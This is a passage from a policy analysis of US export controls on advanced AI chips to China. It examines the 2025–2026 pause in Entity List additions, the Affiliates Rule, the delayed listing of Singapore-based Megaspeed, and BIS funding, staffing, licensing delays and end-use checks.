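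Most of the organizations added in September had little to do with AI. Nine of the 29 are clearly connected to chips: the seven in the Fudan group, and two companies that bought chipmaking equipment for units of SMIC, a large Chinese chip manufacturer. Another four, all called NetForward, have "microelectronics" or "electronic" in their names, but BIS cited only the risk that they would help listed parties get around controls. The rest include biotechnology suppliers to a military medical academy, an institute with ties to China's balloon programme, and traders that sent parts to Russia or Iran. Only the two companies under the foreign direct product rule were listed for making chips that BIS connected with AI. In November 2026, by contrast, BIS justified all seven additions by the risk of diverting advanced computing goods.

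### The companies BIS approved but did not list

By late June 2026, 261 days had passed since the last addition to the Entity List. At its old pace, BIS would have updated the list about seven times in that period. Koren and Spicher call this gap the longest since 2008.

Reuters reported in June that the committee had approved more than 100 companies for listing in 2025, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin, but that the administration had held off listing them to avoid friction with Beijing. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, recounts the report and notes that American officials had already made their case against DeepSeek. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that the company supported China's military and intelligence operations.

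At least 75 of the approved Chinese entities make advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models, according to *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A source also told Reuters that Under Secretary Kessler had been trying to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026) reports that BIS did not answer directly when asked about this, but said it used many policy and enforcement tools every day, including the Entity List.

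The account rests on anonymous sources, but it fits the dates. BIS made its last additions three weeks before the leaders' meeting in South Korea and suspended the Affiliates Rule after it. Beijing also saw a connection between the list and diplomacy. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, repeated China's opposition to the list when asked about the report. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) carried the view that holding back would be "a positive signal" for relations.

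The truce with China doesn't fully explain the pause, because BIS stopped adding companies in every country. Ten of the 29 entries in October 2025 were in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and the truce gave BIS no direct reason to stop listing Turkish companies that supply Russia. Miller & Chevalier mention staff turnover and a long government shutdown among the causes of BIS's general inactivity in this period. These may explain the absence of some non-Chinese companies, but they don't explain the absence of Chinese ones well, because the committee had finished its work and BIS only had to publish the result.

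The administration did not stop naming Chinese companies altogether. On 31 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security added 43 more to its separate list for forced labour in Xinjiang, bringing the total to 187, according to Thompson Hine SmarTrade (2026). That list restricts imports into the United States. The administration seems to have been more cautious about the Entity List, which restricts what China can buy.

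### Why a list of names lags

A company can change its name or set up a new firm faster than officials can collect evidence against it, so the list would lag even if the committee published every decision at once. BIS listed Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. According to Koren and Spicher, Tenco took unrelated names in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS had to change its entry each time. The licence requirement still applies to a listed company under a new name, but a seller who searches the list for that name will find nothing until BIS updates it.

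A separate company that buys for a listed one is harder to catch. GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology acquired equipment for SMIC. BIS had listed the SMIC units in December 2020 but did not list these two companies until September 2025. BIS didn't give the dates of the purchases, so the delay between the purchases and the listing may have been much shorter than those five years. Until September 2025, a seller who checked both names against the list would have found no match.

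BIS's own rules created a gap in the coverage of subsidiaries. Under its "legally distinct" standard, a listing covered a listed company's branches in the same country, even those trading under another name, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that companies could exploit this by creating new firms, and that it had often needed further rules to add affiliates one at a time.

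The evidence requirement slows listing because officials need specific facts about each company, and a firm registered last month has hardly any history. But the standard allows listing for risk alone, and the committee had evidently decided that the facts about the 100-odd approved companies were sufficient.

Adding Chinese firms to the Entity List may also provoke retaliation. In June 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American organizations, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said this was a response to the United States adding Chinese firms to a separate list of companies with military links, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). If China retaliates over that list, American officials have reason to expect a similar or stronger response to 100 new Entity List entries,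 which would restrict purchases much more directly than that list does.

### The Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, was an attempt to cover subsidiaries without naming them. Its 50 percent ownership threshold counts direct and indirect stakes, and sellers have to add together the stakes of all listed owners.

Suppose listed company A holds 30 percent of a joint venture and listed company B holds 25 percent. Under the old standard the venture was free to buy American goods unless BIS named it. Under the Affiliates Rule:

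30 + 25 = 55 percent, which is at least 50, so the restrictions apply.

If A's listing covers all items with a presumption of denial, while B's covers only items on the Commerce Control List with case-by-case review, the venture gets A's stricter terms, even if A holds the smaller stake.

The restrictions then pass down the ownership chain. If the venture owns half of another company, the rule covers that company too, even though A and B's combined economic interest in it is only 27.5 percent (55 percent of 50). The rule treats the venture like a listed owner, so the seller does not multiply the stakes.

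Listed owners can use the same arithmetic to escape the rule. If B sells six points of its stake to an unlisted investor, the listed owners together hold 49 percent and the rule no longer covers the venture. An exporter must still treat a significant minority stake held by a listed owner as a red flag and investigate, but no longer automatically needs a licence. BIS asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold.

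The rule also applies only to companies that a listed company owns. It doesn't cover a sister company with the same unlisted parent or, at least on paper, a shell company that a listed firm secretly controls through a friend's name. It wouldn't have covered Honor after Huawei sold it. The rule therefore works well for ordinary corporate groups but much less well against smugglers, who have every reason to keep a listed owner off the register.

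#### How many companies it would cover

Koren and Spicher give an estimate of 20,000 companies in China alone, nearly 30 times the number of Chinese entities on the list in mid-2024. BIS forecast only about 170 extra licence applications a year from the rule's main changes. In the notice suspending the rule for one year, also in the Federal Register (2025), it expected the suspension to save 245 applications, or roughly one for every 80 of the Chinese companies. Perhaps most of these companies buy few American goods. Sellers might also give up on a customer rather than apply for a licence that BIS will probably refuse, in which case the number of applications greatly understates the rule's effect.

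Nobody has been able to test these forecasts because BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, after 42 days. Throughout those 42 days, a temporary general licence permitted certain transactions with the newly restricted affiliates.

#### The case for it and the objections

The case for the rule is that it applies restrictions based on who controls a company instead of the company's name. BIS can spend less time looking for subsidiaries, and a listed company gains nothing by registering a new subsidiary that it openly owns. The Treasury has used the same 50 percent test for its sanctions for years, so BIS argued that exporters already had the necessary experience.

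Sellers object that the Affiliates Rule makes them do the searching that BIS used to do. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* calls the duties to investigate "eye-popping". Before the rule, a seller could check a customer against the government's Consolidated Screening List. BIS concedes that this list would no longer be complete, and that ownership information is sometimes scarce. Liability is strict, so a seller can be at fault without knowing who owned the buyer. A seller that can't work out the ownership percentage has to resolve the doubt another way, find an applicable exception or apply for a licence.

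BIS's comparison with the Treasury only partly addresses the burden on sellers. Large exporters already have software and staff for tracing ownership, but the Treasury's sanctions list and the Entity List name different companies, so sellers would have to examine many Chinese corporate groups for the first time. The cost seems manageable for a company shipping servers worth millions of dollars, but for a distributor selling cheap components to thousands of small customers, it could exceed the profit on the sale.

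Retaliation has been the more powerful objection. Koren and Spicher write that the rule led to retaliation from China, and the two governments then traded suspensions. BIS's first suspension was due to end automatically on 9 November 2026. Four days before that, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the date to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason.

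China matched the extension on 9 November. Its Commerce Ministry suspended export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). For the same period, it extended the suspension of "unreliable entity list" measures that had barred 11 American firms from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The ministry attributed both decisions to the eighth round of trade talks between the two countries.

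These measures are part of the same bargain, but they can't have been retaliation for the Affiliates Rule, because China imposed them in April 2025, five months before the rule existed. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will resume in January 2027, and sellers can't know until shortly beforehand whether sales to thousands of their customers will need licences.

### What the number of names measures

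A Chinese company needs a licence to receive advanced AI chips whether or not it is on the Entity List, and the headquarters test extends this requirement to its foreign subsidiaries. The halt in additions, which critics often cite as proof that enforcement has weakened, is therefore poor evidence of weaker enforcement for these chips. DeepSeek, for example, has never been free to order Nvidia's best chips. Listing it would mainly affect its access to other American products, and should also exclude it from the case-by-case review that BIS now applies to H200-class chips for China.

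A listing would matter much more for a chipmaker such as ChangXin, because the company can still buy American chipmaking equipment. Of the reported delays, the one in listing the approved chip manufacturers and toolmakers probably weakens the controls most.

The list is also useful against middlemen outside China, which may have no Chinese parent. Before the BIS rule of 19 November 2026, listing a locally owned reseller in Singapore or Malaysia was one of the few ways to stop it from buying controlled AI chips. The seven Megaspeed-related additions appeared in the Federal Register six days after that rule. By then sellers already needed a licence to ship AI chips to such companies, so the listing added less than it would have a month earlier. It still extended the licence requirement to all other items and added a presumption of denial.

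The halt may do more damage to enforcement than is apparent now. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven American export enforcement actions in 2026 up to late June arose from Entity List violations. Because the list is public, sellers can't easily plead ignorance. But these cases take years. BIS penalized Bosch in 2026 for supplying Huawei, which it had listed in 2019. Sales to companies that BIS leaves off the list today can't lead to such cases later, and penalty figures won't reflect that loss for some time.

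The number of additions is a poor measure of enforcement. BIS can make seven additions by naming the members of one corporate group, and the Affiliates Rule, if it returned, could restrict thousands of companies without adding any to the list. The time between the first solid evidence against a company and its listing would be a better measure. But the committee does not announce its votes, so outsiders can calculate this time only for the few companies whose activities attracted public attention before BIS acted.

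## One company's path from suspicion to listing: Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore, is one of the few companies for which outsiders can estimate how long BIS took to get from suspicion to listing. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into it in 2024, and BIS put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Most of the dates in between come from a joint statement that the Justice and Commerce Departments published six days before the listing (Department of Justice, 2026).

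### What Megaspeed does

Megaspeed buys servers containing Nvidia chips, but at least part of the group rents the buildings they run in. Malaysia's trade ministry says the group's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and AI chips for use in rented data centers there (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). One company can therefore own the servers while another owns the building and a customer in a third country uses the computing power. A chip seller may deal only with the company that owns the servers.

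Press reports give the value of the chips but not the number. Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth from Nvidia in recent years, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The South Korean broadcaster YTN, citing Reuters and The Information, reported that at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies through a network linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 190,000 chips. The network may include other firms, so this is not an estimate of Megaspeed's own purchases.

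As with Moonshot's alleged use of servers in Thailand, "reached" could mean smuggling into China, unlicensed deliveries to a Chinese-owned company, or remote access. Much of the remote access may have been lawful before November 2026. BIS has not publicly said which chips, if any, reached unauthorized users.

### From the first inquiry to the listing

Commerce began its inquiry after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. That month BIS agents also carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officials, and interviewed Alice Huang. Singapore's home affairs ministry dates the check to 24 June and says its police interviewed her separately that day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.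 Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, though neither department has said when.

In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to look into allegations of diversion. The department's inquiry was already at least nine months old.

| Date | Event | Time until listing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens its inquiry | 23 to 35 months |
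| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for sales records | About 18 months |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its no-sell list | About 17 months |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS agents make the end-use check | 517 days |
| October 2025 | Senator Cotton asks for an inquiry | About 13 months |
| 13 November 2026 | The Treasury Secretary publicly blames Commerce | 10 days |
| 17 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice issue their joint statement | 6 days |
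| 19 November 2026 | AI chips for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand need a licence | 4 days |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files the listing | 0 |

The 517 days after the check are the most useful interval, because by then Commerce had more than a first suspicion. It had asked for the sales records, visited the company and questioned its chief executive. That same month, the company's main supplier decided to stop selling to it. At its average pace from 2018 to 2024, BIS would have published about 15 rounds of additions in those 517 days.

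The long halt in additions explains only part of the delay. It began after 8 October 2025, 106 days after the check, and BIS had already published two rounds of additions in September and October without including Megaspeed. BIS may not have had enough evidence by then. The departments have not published what the agents found, and a visit to Megaspeed in Singapore could not confirm that Speedmatrix's servers were still in Malaysia.

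Malaysian officials had made their own visits to data centers that Speedmatrix occupied. The ministry called the visits routine monitoring, denied that it had cleared Megaspeed, and in November 2026 was checking for illegal re-exports. Singapore has said that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export restrictions, though it can act if someone breaks Singaporean law.

The harm from the delay depends on whether Megaspeed kept buying, which the published record does not show. Nvidia's no-sell list restrained Nvidia but not the server makers and resellers that handle many of its chips. A reseller who checked the Entity List in early 2026 would not have found Megaspeed on it. BIS can warn individual sellers by private letter, so some may have known more than the list showed. If Megaspeed had no Chinese parent and a reseller had no reason to suspect diversion, the reseller could probably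 have sold to it lawfully until the new licence requirement took effect on 19 November.

### Why BIS waited

The best-supported explanation is that Commerce deferred to prosecutors. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce paused its inquiry after the Justice Department requested the case. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the same point in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Prosecutors can have good reasons to ask a regulator to wait. For example, a parallel case might expose evidence early or make a company less willing to cooperate. Megaspeed says it did cooperate with BIS's inspections.

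But this better explains why Commerce paused its inquiry than why BIS did not list the company sooner. A listing requires no proof of a violation, and the ground BIS eventually gave for this one was general and disclosed no evidence. A listing would hardly have tipped Megaspeed off, since agents had already questioned its chief executive. BIS also listed the company in November 2026 while the criminal investigation was still open, so an open investigation did not by itself prevent a listing. Prosecutors may have objected in 2025 and later withdrawn the objection, but neither department has said so.

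There is less evidence for company influence. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, approached Commerce in August 2025 and claimed that a senior official had authorized the approach, according to a New York Times report relayed by EconoTimes. The timing is awkward for Nvidia because this was between the end-use check and the September additions. However, the account does not include what Teter asked for, and Nvidia had an ordinary reason to contact Commerce, which had requested its records three months earlier. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, so a listing would have cost it little in direct sales, though it might still have wanted to avoid scrutiny of its other customers in the region.

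#### The quarrel between departments

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay in listing Megaspeed on television on 13 November 2026. He said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured listing the company for months (Deccan Chronicle, *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed*, 2026). "Commerce has the pen," he said (Rogelberg, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, 2026). Cantwell also accused Commerce of delaying restrictions despite warnings from other agencies.

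Lutnick's department gave its account four days later in the joint statement with the Department of Justice. The two departments said that Commerce had started the investigation itself and pursued it until prosecutors took over, and they praised the "excellent work" of Commerce under Lutnick. They did not mention the Entity List. Their account rebuts the charge that Commerce ignored Megaspeed, but it doesn't address Bessent's complaint that Commerce delayed the listing. Pereira reports in *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns* that President Trump later backed Lutnick.

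Bessent's account is incomplete too. Commerce does "have the pen" in the sense that BIS publishes additions, but a majority of the End-User Review Committee decides on them, and any member can propose a name. The Trade Representative has no seat. If the Treasury was taking part, it could have joined State and Defense to outvote Commerce with three of the five votes. If it wasn't, State and Defense had only two of four votes, short of a majority. So perhaps nobody formally proposed Megaspeed, or the supporters lacked the votes, or the committee approved the name and BIS held it back. Only in the last case would the blame clearly fall on Commerce, and the committee doesn't publish the votes that would show which of these happened.

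From October 2025, the trade truce with China may also have contributed to the delay, particularly because one of the seven companies belongs to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Bessent announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule under that truce, so if the truce also held up this listing, Commerce was not solely responsible.

The quarrel probably sped up the listing. BIS filed it ten days after Bessent's interview, when Congress was already considering a bill to force a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days. The timing is circumstantial evidence, but the departments have not pointed to any new evidence from November that would explain it better.

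### Seven names and the denials

The listing took effect the day BIS filed the rule, two days before the Federal Register published it, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). The seven companies are Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, Megaspeed (Thailand), and three that Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) places in Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. BIS listed "7Road International" as an alias of the Singaporean and Thai Megaspeed companies.

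Malaysia's trade ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as listed under Malaysia, according to The Star's *Two Malaysian entities added to US BIS entity list* (2026). The confusion may come from "PT", the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. The discrepancy is small, but it could cause a seller who filters the list by country to miss a name.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. It has hired a US law firm to review its compliance with export controls, and says Alice Huang left in August 2025. MSFusion says it is independent and has no equity links with Megaspeed, according to The Star's *M'sian firm on US trade blacklist denies equity links with S'porean entity* (2026). Even if true, this would not be enough to overturn the listing, because BIS can list a company for the risk it poses without showing who owns it.

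The dispute over Apex is similar. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies Apex as an Alibaba subsidiary, although BIS did not name a parent in the rule. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted advanced chips subject to US export restrictions and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights. Alibaba's denial and BIS's allegation could both be true, because BIS alleged a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or might become involved in diversion. BIS has not publicly explained how Apex is connected to Megaspeed, which makes the allegation hard for Alibaba to rebut and for anyone else to assess.

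Apex is a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, so it already needed a licence for controlled AI chips under the headquarters test. The listing extends that requirement to every other item subject to the EAR, which is a smaller change than the publicity suggests.

Diversion by Megaspeed remains an allegation. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against the company as of 24 November 2026, the day after the listing, and the joint statement refers only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

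### The missing footnote

The foreign direct product rule covers certain foreign-made items, and BIS uses footnotes on the Entity List to apply versions of it to particular companies. Chris McGuire, the former official who had criticized BIS's May guidance, pointed out that the Megaspeed listing lacks the usual footnote. On this reading, the listing would leave some foreign-made goods unrestricted, which could be a serious omission because Megaspeed mainly buys chips made in Taiwan.

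BIS rejected this reading. Its spokesperson, Thomas Wackman, said exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. A Commerce official added that existing rules already gave BIS jurisdiction over all AI chips shipped abroad, according to Pereira.

BIS has the better argument about Nvidia's chips. The foreign direct product rule still covers advanced chips worldwide, so a chip such as the H100 is subject to the EAR even when an Entity List entry has no footnote. The Megaspeed listing covers everything subject to the EAR, including these chips.

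McGuire's point still matters for other equipment. Suppose a foreign company makes a network switch with American tools but little American content, and no other rule brings the switch under the EAR. The listing could require a licence to sell that switch to Megaspeed only if it included a footnote. A data center needs switches, storage and ordinary processors as well as AI chips, so omitting the footnote makes it easier for Megaspeed to keep its existing servers running, but little or no easier to buy Nvidia chips.

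### How far one case can go

Whether or not Megaspeed diverted any chips, its case shows that a company can be under federal investigation and on its main supplier's private blacklist for well over a year without appearing on the public list that would warn other sellers. It also shows that BIS can list a company while a criminal investigation is still open.

One case is not enough to establish how often such long delays occur. Outsiders know the dates because unusual publicity led two departments to disclose details of an open investigation. They don't see the companies that BIS investigated and listed within weeks, or those it investigated and cleared. The publicity also probably shortened the delay, so without it Megaspeed might have stayed off the list for more than 517 days.

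The 100 or so companies that the committee reportedly approved in 2025 suggest that long waits are not unique to Megaspeed. They are not a close comparison, because they had already passed the vote and nobody has disclosed when the committee first voted on Megaspeed. To calculate a typical delay, an auditor would need to know when BIS opened each inquiry, when an agency proposed the name, when the committee voted and when BIS published the result, including for inquiries that ended without a listing.

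## What audits, budgets and inspections show

When BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, the bureau had about 150 criminal investigators and 12 officers posted abroad. They covered everything BIS controls, including firearms, aircraft parts and AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gives the average caseload per field agent as 23 in one passage and 26 in another. Agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically had 6 to 10 cases. The gap is large, although BIS wrote the document to ask Congress for money and the agencies may count cases differently.

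BIS said that hiring 193 more agents would bring the average down to between 6 and 10 cases per agent. The upper figure is roughly right, since 150 agents with 23 cases each have 3,450 cases, or about 10 each if shared among 343 agents. But BIS also said that each agent had another 19 leads. If all of those became cases, 343 agents would have about 18 each, still well above the FBI's load.

### What Congress paid for

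Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. This was $44 million more than the year before but $68 million less than BIS had requested. It was also more than the $211 million a Senate committee had approved in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The fiscal year began in October 2025, but President Trump did not sign the appropriations act until 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

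The $44 million is the increase for the whole bureau, although Miller & Chevalier describe it as money for enforcement and the protection of sensitive technology. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July 2026 that the enforcement unit's fiscal 2026 budget was $122 million (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The unit had $86 million in fiscal 2024, so its budget grew by about $36 million.

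| Fiscal year | Whole bureau | Enforcement unit | Enforcement positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | $192 million | 473 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

BIS asked for another $215 million for fiscal 2027, including $179 million for its enforcement unit. The request would add 290 agents and 40 officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. A House bill would provide the full $450 million requested, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. A Senate draft dated 12 November would provide about $414 million (Senate Appropriations Committee 2026). Either version would raise the bureau's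 budget by more than three quarters, but Congress had enacted neither by early December, two months into the fiscal year.

The table shows how many positions BIS is allowed to fill, and the number of people at work can be much lower. New agents also need time to build cases. The fiscal 2026 money arrived too late to affect what BIS did in 2025, including its handling of Megaspeed.

### Who left BIS

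Two claims that BIS lost a fifth of its staff have different origins. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in July 2026 that "roughly 20%" of staff had gone (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She took the number from a GAO report. That figure covers the entire Commerce Department, most of which does not work on export controls.

BIS's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024, which implies that about 430 people remained. The data come from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, and were cited in an April 2026 Bloomberg article, reprinted in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

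Bloomberg also examined the Export Administration, the unit that writes rules and reviews licence applications, using LinkedIn profiles, the agency's website and interviews. Nearly a fifth of its 218 employees had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. An office that worked with allies on export controls had no staff.

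Nine of the senior officials who left BIS had worked there for ten years or more under both parties, though a person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who didn't want to change how they worked. That may be true of some of them. The person also said that BIS aimed to have 100 additional staff in place by July, but most of the new money was for enforcement posts. Even if BIS met that target, it would have replaced experienced rule writers largely with new agents.

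GAO had already criticized BIS for not making a long-term workforce plan since 2016, even though the bureau's work had grown with the controls on China and Russia, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). BIS officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next budget request. Without a long-term plan, it is hard to judge whether 669 enforcement positions would be too many or too few.

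GAO's audit also examined the conditions BIS attaches to licences, which can limit how a buyer uses an item. GAO urged BIS to consult the Defense, State and Energy Departments, which help review applications, before changing or removing a condition. A shipment that follows a loosened licence breaks no rule, so more agents would not fix this weakness.

BIS's technical systems have drawn complaints too. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told congressional appropriators that modernizing them was long overdue.

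### How long licences take

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in fiscal 2023. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives averages of 60 days for 2024 and 62 for 2025. Nearly all the increase therefore came before the present leadership took office. Warren's letter and a survey report by the US-China Business Council (2026) compare 2025 with 2023 and omit 2024, which makes the new administration look responsible for the slowdown.

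The official average may understate the delay because it leaves out applications that BIS has not yet decided, however long they have waited. The Business Council found companies with applications pending for one to two years, while 56 percent of respondents said that comparable applications had taken one to three months before this administration. Only 30 percent thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. These companies trade with China, the destination for which BIS has the most reason to be slow, so their experience is probably worse than the average exporter's.

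The Semiconductor Industry Association's members reported waits of 76 days for licences to export chips to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg compared this with the 38 days of 2023, but that earlier figure covers applications from all industries. The person familiar with BIS pointed out that chips for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is blacklisted, so these would be unusual cases. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, another survey of exporters, also found long waits, but semiconductor companies are overrepresented in its sample.

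BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, down from nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023, partly because of a 43-day government shutdown and because companies applied less often. Bloomberg's sources described a months-long pause in licensing in early 2025 and said that Kessler insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. The person familiar with the bureau said that tighter central control had not caused a backlog. If Bloomberg's sources are right, hiring more licensing officers would have a limited effect, because their work would still have to wait for Kessler's review.

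These delays are weak evidence of an enforcement gap, because a slow licence holds up a lawful sale rather than allowing an unlawful one. The loss of licensing staff matters to enforcement because an engineer in the Export Administration has to determine whether an item needed a licence before an agent can get a warrant or a prosecutor can file charges. In mid-2025 BIS had 33 technical staff doing this work for about 150 investigators, or one for every 4.5. BIS requested 19 more technical staff and 193 more agents and said this would keep the ratio similar, but 52 technical staff for 343 agents is one for every 6.6. The fiscal 2027 request adds 38 specialists, which suggests that BIS has noticed the bottleneck.

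### How much an end-use check can cover

In an end-use check, an American official visits a foreign company to confirm that it is a suitable buyer or that an item is where the exporter said it would be. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from just over 1,440 in 60 countries the year before. All but 54 of the 2025 checks took place after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88 percent of the year's checks.

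The annual report does not give the number of end-use checks that found the goods in place, the number that failed, or the number that were inconclusive. An August 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress each year on these checks, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025), so better figures may follow.

An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) counts more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024, worth over $500 billion. Setting applications against checks gives a rough measure of coverage:

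2024: 45,000 ÷ 1,440 = about 31 applications per check

2025: 30,500 ÷ 1,840 = about 17 applications per check

Coverage, measured as checks per licence application, seems to have nearly doubled, but more because applications fell than because checks increased. This measure is crude because one licence can cover many shipments, BIS also checks goods that needed no licence, and the two counts don't cover exactly the same months.

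The comparison is harder for AI chips, because BIS does not say how many checks involved them and sales records do not reliably show where chips go. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but said that less than 2 percent came from goods shipped there.

One criminal case gives a sense of scale. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. At $40,000 a chip, the price assumed earlier for Megaspeed's network:

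$2.5 billion ÷ $40,000 = 62,500 chips, or about 7,800 servers of eight chips

7,800 servers ÷ 1,840 checks = about 4 servers per check

One alleged scheme involved about four servers for every check of any kind that BIS made worldwide in fiscal 2025.

An officer can check many servers in one visit, so the task is more feasible than that ratio suggests. If the 7,800 servers had been in groups of 100, 78 visits would have covered them, and BIS could manage that many. The difficulty is knowing which buildings to visit, and someone can move the servers the day after the officer leaves. Counting servers also does not show who is using them over a network, which BIS has also had to find out since November 2026.

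The audit evidence on the quality of checks concerns firearms exports. GAO's *Export Controls* found that staffing gaps, limited training, potentially conflicting duties and poor data on timeliness hampered BIS's monitoring. Chips raise different technical problems, but BIS relies on the same small group of officers abroad for both.

### Inspecting in someone else's country

An American export control officer has no power to enter a warehouse in Malaysia or question its owner, so a visit requires the company's cooperation and, in practice, the host government's consent. In Singapore, local law enforcement officials joined the visit to Megaspeed. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges visits and can delay them, which gives companies time to prepare.

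In October 2022, BIS announced a policy to deter host governments from obstructing its checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, which means that sellers can no longer use licence exceptions to supply the company and must obtain a signed statement from it. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. The policy penalises the company even when its government is to blame, on the theory that companies will press their governments to cooperate. The threat must have been less convincing between October 2025 and November 2026, when BIS was adding nobody to the Entity List.

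The officers' locations also limit their reach. In mid-2025 the 12 officers were posted in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. Of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026, only Singapore had a post. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, yet the Taipei post was a recent addition, as was the one in Helsinki, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says*.

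Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the new budget would increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. This would let BIS visit more places more often, and make unannounced return visits where the host country allows them. The additional officers would have no more legal authority than the 12 officers had.

### What other governments enforce

Host governments can search premises and arrest people, which American officers can't do there, but they act under their own laws. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Ministers said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. The alleged crime was deceiving the supplier, so prosecutors did not have to enforce an American export rule. This approach doesn't help when the supplier knows the truth.

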